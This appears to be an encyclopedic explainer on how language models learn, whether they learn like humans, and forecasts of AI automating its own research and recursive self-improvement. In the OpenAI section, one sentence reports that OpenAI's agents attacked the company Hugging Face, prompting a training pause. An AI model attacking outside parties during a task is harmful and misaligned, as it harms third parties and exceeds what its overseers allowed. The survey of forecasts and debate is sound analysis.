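# Whether current machine learning approaches human-level learning, and how far AI can automate AI research

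## How machines learn and what AI research consists of

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from data and practice rather than from rules written by a programmer. The best-known products of machine learning are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models write text and code, and can carry out long tasks on a computer when given access to one. People still have one clear advantage over them, which is that a child learning to speak or a new employee learning a job needs far less material than a model does. The companies that build the models have begun to give them a growing share of the work of building the next ones. Researchers disagree about whether that work could eventually speed itself up, and whether this would first require machines that learn more like people.

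### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, describes the basic loop. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for each possible next token, a selection rule picks one, and the calculation repeats with that token added. The model produces all its text this way. The stages of training differ in how they change the parameters that determine the scores. The example of a new programming language, here called Tarn, illustrates these differences.

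Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers run the network over an enormous collection of books, web pages and source code, and at each position a training program compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, averaged over all N tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

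If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69, and at a probability of 0.9 it is only 0.11. After each batch of text, the training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. If the collection holds many thousands of Tarn programs, lowering the error requires learning which symbol closes a block, what arguments a library function takes, and how Tarn programmers usually lay out a loop. The parameters store this along with what the model learned from the rest of the text. The resulting model can continue a Tarn program, but it may respond to a question about Tarn with three more questions, because the training text also contains lists of questions.

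Fine-tuning trains those existing parameters further on new data, usually a much smaller and more carefully selected set. Developers might collect requests for Tarn code, pair each with a good answer, and apply the same error formula. A few thousand such pairs add little knowledge of the language. They mostly change how the model uses the knowledge it has, so that it responds to a request with an answer. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, for example when a company trains a model on internal code written in its own private dialect of Tarn.

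In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from good example answers. Developers might ask for a Tarn function that sorts dates and write automatic tests for it. The model makes several attempts, the tests mark each one, and the training program makes the token choices behind successful attempts more likely and those behind failed attempts less likely. Developers need a way to recognise a correct solution, but they don't have to supply one. The model can therefore pick up working habits that finished programs seldom record, such as running half-written code to see where it breaks. The method's weak point is the marking. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that training models on their own output works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it cannot.

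Suppose Tarn came out last week, after all this training had ended, so the parameters contain no information about it. If a user pastes the Tarn manual into the prompt and asks for a program, a strong model will often write one that works, because the same fixed parameters now compute their scores from text that includes the manual. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the parameters, so in a new conversation without the manual, the model again has no information about Tarn.

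Users can also get better results from an unchanged model by giving it more computation, which it can use to write out intermediate steps, produce several drafts, or revise a draft after a test fails. Sunehag distinguishes these gains from those of training, which can change how well a model performs with the same amount of computation.

Much of this extra computation now happens inside agents. Chen and colleagues define an agent as a model in a loop. The model reads the state of some files or tools, chooses an action such as running a command, reads the outcome, and repeats these steps until a stopping rule applies. The harness is the software around the model, including its instructions, tools and stored notes. An agent that has worked on Tarn can save a file of hints and load it next time, which gives it a memory outside the parameters. Chen and colleagues rank changes made during use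 by how long they last. A revised answer lasts only for the task, temporary updates to the parameters last for a session, and changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely.

### Three meanings of "learning like a human"

A claim that models do or do not learn like people can refer to any of three abilities, and evidence about one settles little about the others.

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A programmer who already knows two or three languages might write passable Tarn after an afternoon with the manual and some exercises, whereas a model needs vastly more Tarn to learn it through pretraining. But the programmer starts with a prior, which is whatever a learner assumes or knows before it meets a new task. A pretrained model with the manual in its prompt also has a prior, and it needs no more Tarn than the programmer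 did. How the two compare in sample efficiency therefore depends heavily on whether one counts the data that went into the prior.

Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from the ones a learner was trained on. A model might write thousands of routine Tarn scripts correctly and then fail on a program structured unlike anything in its training data. Sunehag notes that a model may reproduce memorised text or recall test answers from its training data, or it may have acquired a method that reduces work across a broad range of tasks. Scores on familiar problems do not show which it has done. Some new cases also differ from the training data more than others, and another sorting exercise differs much less than a kind of problem that nobody has posed in Tarn before.

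Continual learning means continuing to learn during use and retaining what was learned without losing older skills. A programmer is better in her second month with Tarn than in her first, largely because of the mistakes she made in the first. A model with fixed parameters has the same abilities on its thousandth Tarn task as on its first, apart from whatever its harness has stored. A system can have some of the three abilities and entirely lack others. An agent with a manual in its prompt may learn quickly but retain nothing, and a system that stored every task it encountered might retain everything but still fail on anything new.

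### What AI researchers do

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, defines AI research as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Standard job descriptions are too coarse to show how much of this work AI could take over. The American occupational database O\*NET, for example, lists tasks for computer scientists as broad as analysing problems that involve hardware and software. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, therefore breaks the work into more than sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI has since used the phases to sort its own researchers' use of coding agents. The middle column below follows the short descriptions in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The examples belong to an imaginary project to make a model better at Tarn.

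| Phase | What it covers | A task in the Tarn project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Choose whether a training recipe that helped a small model deserves an expensive large run |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Plan a fair comparison between two mixtures of Tarn code and Tarn manuals |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write Tarn exercises with automatic tests for reinforcement learning |
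| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving | Watch the training run, notice that the error has jumped, and restart from the last good copy |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Find out why scores rose on short exercises and fell on long programs |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write the memo from which another team will decide whether to adopt the recipe |

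The phases form a loop, since the analysis of one experiment informs the choice of the next, but they take very different amounts of time. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, based on interviews with eight researchers, reports that hypotheses are quick to produce and implementation is slow, and that both are crucial. AI that built and ran experiments could therefore free much of a researcher's day, but the researcher would still make the decisions. Those decisions draw on what people in the field call research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. They also determine how a laboratory uses its compute, the computing power available for training models and running experiments. No laboratory has enough compute to try everything.

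Epoch AI split the tasks that require taste especially finely because people disagree about them. It acknowledges that a list of human tasks could be irrelevant if AI systems make progress in some other way. For instance, two AI systems may not need the memo in the last row.

### From assistance to running the whole cycle

"AI does research" can describe a chatbot that drafts ten lines of code or a system that needs no researchers. In the weakest case, AI assists a person who directs the work, hands over small pieces of it and reviews everything the AI produces. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this was the usual arrangement at the company between 2023 and 2025, when staff copied short snippets from a chatbot into their text editors.

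At the next degree of automation, AI does whole tasks under direction. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. The engineer had chosen the problem, and the company would have known quickly whether the fix worked.

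AI that runs the entire research cycle would also choose the problem, judge the result and decide what to do next, repeatedly going through all six phases. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. A laboratory could have fifty tasks rated 5 and still depend on people for the few decisions that connect them. Chen and colleagues instead look at who validates a change: a person reviews each one, an automatic signal evaluates changes while people audit the outcomes, or no person reviews anything. Nearly all the papers in their survey fall into the second category.

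Machines could run the research cycle without running it well. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes three milestones from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A field reaches adequacy when machines can barely keep producing without any people. At parity, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would raise productivity. A laboratory that had only reached adequacy could be fully automated but would still have good reason to keep its staff.

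### Recursive self-improvement

The idea that machines might take over their own design predates language models by half a century. The British mathematician Irving John Good had described the mechanism by 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), but the classic statement is his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The writer Vernor Vinge later reproduced the key passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought somebody would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He added that it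 would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The word "unquestionably" is the weak point, because a machine's ability to design a better one does not settle how much better the new machine will be or how hard the following step will be. In a 2010 passage that Cunningham quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise that increases in intelligence must lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add that even full automation may not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some scarce input slows progress. Suppose each generation works 10% faster than the last, but the next improvement of the same size takes 20% more work. Each round then takes about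 9% longer than the one before, even though machines do all the work.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems so that each round makes the next round of improvement more effective. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats "self" as a purely structural term, and the improving system may be a whole laboratory of models, people and computers. Anthropic uses the phrase more narrowly, only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, has elsewhere called that the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity gains compound. Autonomy and compounding are separate properties, and the 9% example shows autonomy without compounding.

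A system that only gets better at its tasks does not meet the definition, because one improvement may not help produce the next. For example, a model that trains on its own successful Tarn programs becomes better at Tarn. Unless that also makes it better at improving models, it starts the second round no better at improving them than it was in the first, and the easy gains have already been made. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, had this distinction in mind. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his meaning as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks.

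Under Sunehag's test for this distinction, a system makes a recursive gain when it helps build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less work, or for which the same resources produce a larger improvement. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue across a chain of systems. If three successive improvements of equal size took 100 units of work each, the system would be improving steadily but not recursively. If they took 100, 80 and 64 units, they would meet the test for as long as the pattern held.

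How quickly improvements arrive is a poor substitute for this measurement. Sunehag points out that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more total work, because more machines and more shared knowledge go into it. A rising share of AI labour is not enough either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that AI can do more of the work without making the next improvement any easier. The experimental evidence is still modest. In a survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later ones, but they find no study that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

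### What AI can do in December 2026

By December 2026 AI does whole research tasks under human direction, and several leading laboratories report that it writes most of their new code. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Large teams of agents can also solve problems that had defeated specialists. Also in September, as Sunehag recounts, roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents working for 88 hours proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time under a smooth external force. AI has taken over much less of the choice of what to study. High-level planning makes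 up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's research agents write, and people there still set the research goals, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide on scaling, pausing and releasing systems. In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system at any company that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

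## The case that AI research will soon speed itself up

People who expect AI research to speed itself up within a few years think that most progress in the field comes from fairly routine work, and that AI is quickly taking this work over. They accept that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda, but think this matters less than it seems. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark at Anthropic have made this case in the most detail. OpenAI has set dates for automating its own research, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to calculate when AI research will be automated.

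### The argument

The argument starts from how AI has advanced so far. Clark argues in *Automating AI Research* that the work is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, see what breaks, fix that and enlarge it again. The policy writer Dean Ball adds, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, that much of this work is software engineering.

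AI already does much of that engineering. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems. The company also asks each new model to speed up the same small training program. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster. The result depends on how inefficient the original program was, and people had set both the goal and the measure of success.

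AI can also do a growing share of the work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Favaro and Clark point out that the time horizon of the best models now doubles about every four months, instead of every seven as it did before. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks Anthropic's staff gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, though another instance of Claude judged the results.

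Research taste is the hardest step to automate. Favaro and Clark concede that today's training methods may never produce it, but they suspect that models will eventually acquire it, as they did the ability to explain jokes. Their evidence is a test on 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. The best model's suggested next step beat the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. When the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time, so the test shows that models are improving but not that they match researchers. The Go program AlphaGo played a famously original move in 2016, and Clark sees the lack of anything comparable in the ten years since as weak evidence against machine creativity. He wrote that in May 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and the objection now looks weaker,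 at least for mathematics.

If a model could do a researcher's job, a laboratory could run many copies of it at once. Ball expects the effective workforce of each leading laboratory to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them agents. OpenAI calculates that by mid-August 2026 its research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. This measures running time, which is weak evidence of how useful the work was. Running more copies also leaves less computing power for the experiments they are supposed to run.

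In the last step, these automated researchers build better models, which then become better researchers. Clark thinks there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He expects an earlier demonstration on a smaller model, because the leading models are expensive and take many people to build.

Kokotajlo has also answered the objection that current models learn too poorly to automate AI research. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he finds continual learning and data efficiency the most plausible limitations, and he would not be surprised if models had covered only a small part of the distance to human level on both. But he doubts that automating research requires human-level performance on either. A company could make up for poor data efficiency by pooling the experience of all its deployed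 agents. In place of true continual learning, it could update the parameters regularly and give agents very large stores of files. Once research had sped up, he thinks, AI would help to find the missing methods. His argument holds only if scaled-up versions of current systems can speed up research before those methods are found.

### Anthropic's fallback claim and its three futures

Favaro and Clark also argue that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste. They say setting direction takes up only a single-digit percentage of the work. If people did only that and Claude did the rest, each researcher could direct far more work. In his own essay, Clark similarly writes that fairly uncreative systems could still improve themselves, only more slowly.

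If people choose the research directions, which is 5% of the work, and AI does the other 95% instantly, output can rise at most 20-fold, because people still take as long as before to do their part. This gain would be enormous, but it would happen only once. For progress to compound, each new model would also have to make the human decisions quicker or make each experiment more valuable. Anthropic's figures on code and completed tasks don't show either happening.

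The essay describes three possible futures:

- **The trend stalls.** The judgement of a great researcher may not come from more compute and data, or chips and electricity may run short. Today's AI would still spread through the economy. Favaro and Clark think this unlikely because every capability they can measure has followed the same curve, and none has bent yet.
- **Efficiency gains compound.** AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Favaro and Clark believe that we are probably heading here, and they report that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.
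- **AI systems build their own successors.** Progress then depends on compute and on how fast the systems find more efficient methods. People mostly oversee and verify the work.

The reason for dismissing the first future is fairly weak. Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential until shortly before it does, so the lack of a slowdown so far is little evidence of when one might come.

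### OpenAI's two milestones

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. By its own measurements OpenAI met the first goal on time, but on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention.

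OpenAI describes the 2028 system as one that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the field that tries to make AI behave as people intend. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), the system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. So OpenAI could meet this goal while people still made the most important decisions. Clark's forecast for the end of 2028, by contrast, is about AI that needs no people.

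The company also doubts that it should go as fast as it can, and says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Kahn reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Forecasts of rapid progress usually assume that nobody will slow down deliberately, which is a large assumption given this evidence.

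### How the AI Futures Project makes its forecasts

The project's main tool is a computer model, published in December 2025, that simulates many possible futures under different assumptions. Its first stage ends with an automated coder, meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate when this might happen, the forecasters extend the trend in time horizons measured by METR, a research nonprofit, and guess what horizon an automated coder would need. They then adjust the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, which would delay the automated coder. They also adjust it for AI's help with research and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last, either of which would make it arrive sooner.

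The second stage ends when AI becomes a superhuman researcher, meaning that a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. How long this takes depends mostly on how quickly research taste improves and how much a shortage of compute limits the benefit of faster coding. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the main question is whether its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In 38% of the simulations, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last.

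The forecasters say that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. These guesses strongly affect the output, which each forecaster then adjusts by personal judgement. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a simpler, eight-input version, which put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032.

By August 2026 the project preferred a different way to date the automated coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain. It uses uplift, which is how many times more work programmers get done with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

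$$U(t) = 1 + (U_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Here $U_0$ is today's uplift, $t$ is the time from now and $d$ is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI could replace all the programmers. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

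Small changes in the inputs shift this date a lot. Anthropic's staff surveys imply a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in an experiment, the date would slip to about May 2029. METR thought its range was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, but the surveys probably err in the other direction.

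Kokotajlo was encouraged that forecasts from time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue all gave nearly the same date. However, he had chosen the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### From AI 2027 to November 2026

The project became widely known through AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median, the date by which he gave even odds, was already 2028. Many readers nevertheless took the scenario for a confident prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

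The forecasts have moved in both directions since then. The medians below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the later updates. The milestone varies by row, so only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. "Top-expert AI" means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

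| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-expert AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Top-expert AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Most of this change came from correcting the method rather than from new evidence. The old model left out the compute that experiments need and the growing difficulty of finding improvements to AI software, and a bug inflated its estimate of how much early AI would help. In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again, partly because time horizons were growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that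 he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

The largest change followed METR's estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening so soon below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of top-expert AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

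They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the uplift reported by staff gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research tasks gives late 2027. They also looked at only those of their model's simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the median one, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027.

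This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic's staff. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's report. The filtering method discards more than 96% of the simulations and keeps those with the fastest assumptions, which naturally predict that the next milestone is close. If the model was wrong in some other way, these simulations may be no better a guide than the discarded ones, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move earlier but gives a superhuman researcher in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%.

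### How well past forecasts have done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numerical predictions in their AI 2027 scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction, though. In August 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's.

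Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be too slow. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd himself, more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, even though it predicted faster progress than occurred. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in another survey were close on most benchmarks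 for 2025, and almost exactly right on FrontierMath.

This record counts against people who expected AI's abilities to level off, but the case for self-improvement depends more narrowly on how much AI speeds up AI research. The evidence on that is confusing. A critic in Second Thoughts pointed out that, by AI 2027's own estimate, this speed-up had reached only 17% of what the project predicted, and that the 65% average made this hard to see. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. By November the project estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of its scenario. Either AI's contribution grew extremely fast in 2026 or at least one of these estimates was badly wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives some reason to doubt the November estimate. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's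 agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would imply.

In Todd's comparison, company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, OpenAI's automated researcher, due 18 months after the intern, would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

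## The case that current methods lack human-like learning

Forecasts of rapid AI self-improvement mostly extrapolate from trends in what models can do. Some critics accept those trends but attribute them to growing amounts of training data, and think machines have become little better at learning. They believe current methods lack something basic to human intelligence that more compute will not supply. They disagree sharply about how long it will take to find the missing element and what would happen once it is found.

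### Patel's argument from training data

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes this case in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He argues that models got better mainly because companies gave them broader and better data, and used more compute to produce it.

Patel counts reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, because the model trains on its own successful attempts. This only works if the model can already succeed sometimes, so companies also need people to show it how. Firms such as Mercor and Surge advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, or lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of such experts, who write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes.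 The model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

Patel rejects the common objection that evolution gave people the equivalent of pretraining. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, he replies, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. The genome is too small to store what the brain knows, though evolution may have tuned how the brain learns. Others object that children also learn from everything they see and hear, but Patel points out that blind and deaf people take in much less and are just as intelligent. He also calculates that making models larger would close only a small part of the gap.

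An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn one more programming language, but Patel thinks a pretrained model does. This is his best point, and it holds even if pretraining is a fair match for evolution and childhood combined. Both learners already have a prior, so the prior can't easily explain the difference.

However, Patel offers no measurement of this. Companies hire experts to get dependable commercial performance, and they may hire far more than a model needs to learn a skill. A model can also learn a new programming language in context without any experts, but it loses the language when the conversation ends, so Patel's claim is more convincing for skills that a model retains.

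Patel also cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He concludes that data must be what matters, because rivals can easily copy a model's outputs and train on them but can't copy unpublished training tricks. This doesn't follow, because rivals would also catch up quickly if a laboratory discovered a better training method. The method would improve its model's answers, and rivals could train on those answers without learning the method.

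AI can still be profitable, because a company pays to teach a skill once and can then use it in billions of sessions. Patel expects AI to do well at common tasks and to struggle in jobs that regularly involve problems unlike the training data. He thinks software engineering is one of these jobs, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He leaves open whether AI systems that learn this inefficiently could do the research needed to fix the problem.

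### Sutton and LeCun on learning from text

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to what language models learn from. An animal learns by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. A language model learns from a fixed collection of human writing, and pretraining rewards it for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. After training, its parameters usually stay fixed. Sutton thinks this training suits models poorly to learning how actions change the world, though he doesn't consider them useless. His objection is weaker for code, where models now run their programs and learn from the results, although this still mostly happens before release and on tasks with checkable answers.

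Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, may well lead to human-level AI but that language models won't. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn to predict the consequences of their actions and use those predictions to plan. He has also estimated that a four-year-old has taken in more than 50 times as much visual data as there is text in a large model's training set. If he is right about the importance of vision, children learn from a great deal of data, though of a different kind, which is hard to reconcile with Patel's argument. But the abilities of people born blind suggest that vision matters less than LeCun's figure implies.

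### Byrnes on the brain's undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the brain is proof that there is a far better learning method than current ones. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm repeated throughout, and that its connections start out random. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet the same design, unmodified, let people invent farming, science and rockets. A person can also learn to operate a new kind of robot by remote control with a few hours of practice, without anyone running a research project first.

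According to Byrnes, language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating human text. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created a new sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes expects that a language model trained on data with no grammatical text would never do the same.

In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes describes a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The concepts in them depend on one another. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense without matrix multiplication. The model must work through this whole chain in a fixed number of layers to produce a token,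 then start again with the same parameters for the next one. If a student spent weeks on the same books, the connections in her brain would change, and sentences that had been gibberish would begin to make sense.

One reader objected that the model can write notes as it goes, so each calculation could start from a better explanation than the last, and that reinforcement learning could train the model to write notes that suit it. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations and that notes only add text for the same fixed parameters to interpret, though nobody has run the experiment.

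Byrnes also thinks that the missing method would need very little hardware. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. That fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. He guesses that one such card could run a human-level system at human speed, and even train it from scratch. The estimate depends on disputed ideas about what the brain computes, and nobody can test it directly until somebody finds the method.

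### Bouchard's case against scaling

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from very little new data. A large stock of slowly learned skills is not enough, because the world changes and fixed skills go out of date. By this definition, a system that did most office work after enormous amounts of training would still not be an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

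Bouchard argues that more data and compute cannot make up for slow learning. The data for many skills doesn't exist, since hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations, for example. Electricity is another limit. Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up language models' reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), Bouchard argues that scaling will not solve six problems: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability.

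Part of this case is out of date, because current models can find new results. In November 2025 Bouchard wrote that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, and doubted that even a million times more data and compute would change this. About six months later an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) lists this among several new results from AI, including two in codebreaking.

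Byrnes gives a more careful reading of these results in the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). He argues that pretraining gives a model the whole structure of ideas that mathematicians have built over centuries, and that reinforcement learning then adjusts it slightly. Mathematicians could understand the unit distance result with concepts they already had. He thinks LLMs lack the kind of learning shown by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which built its own knowledge of each game from nothing and surpassed what people knew.

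Byrnes still maintains that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will, but admits he finds it tricky to turn this into predictions of what the models will fail to do. Without such predictions, the models' successes and failures can't be strong evidence for or against his view.

### A sudden jump or a long wait

Byrnes and Bouchard agree that AGI needs a method nobody has found, but expect very different futures. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the method would arrive in 5 to 25 years. He thinks that once it did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further work and no more than two years. AI 2027, by contrast, assumes that millions of person-years of research separate those two points.

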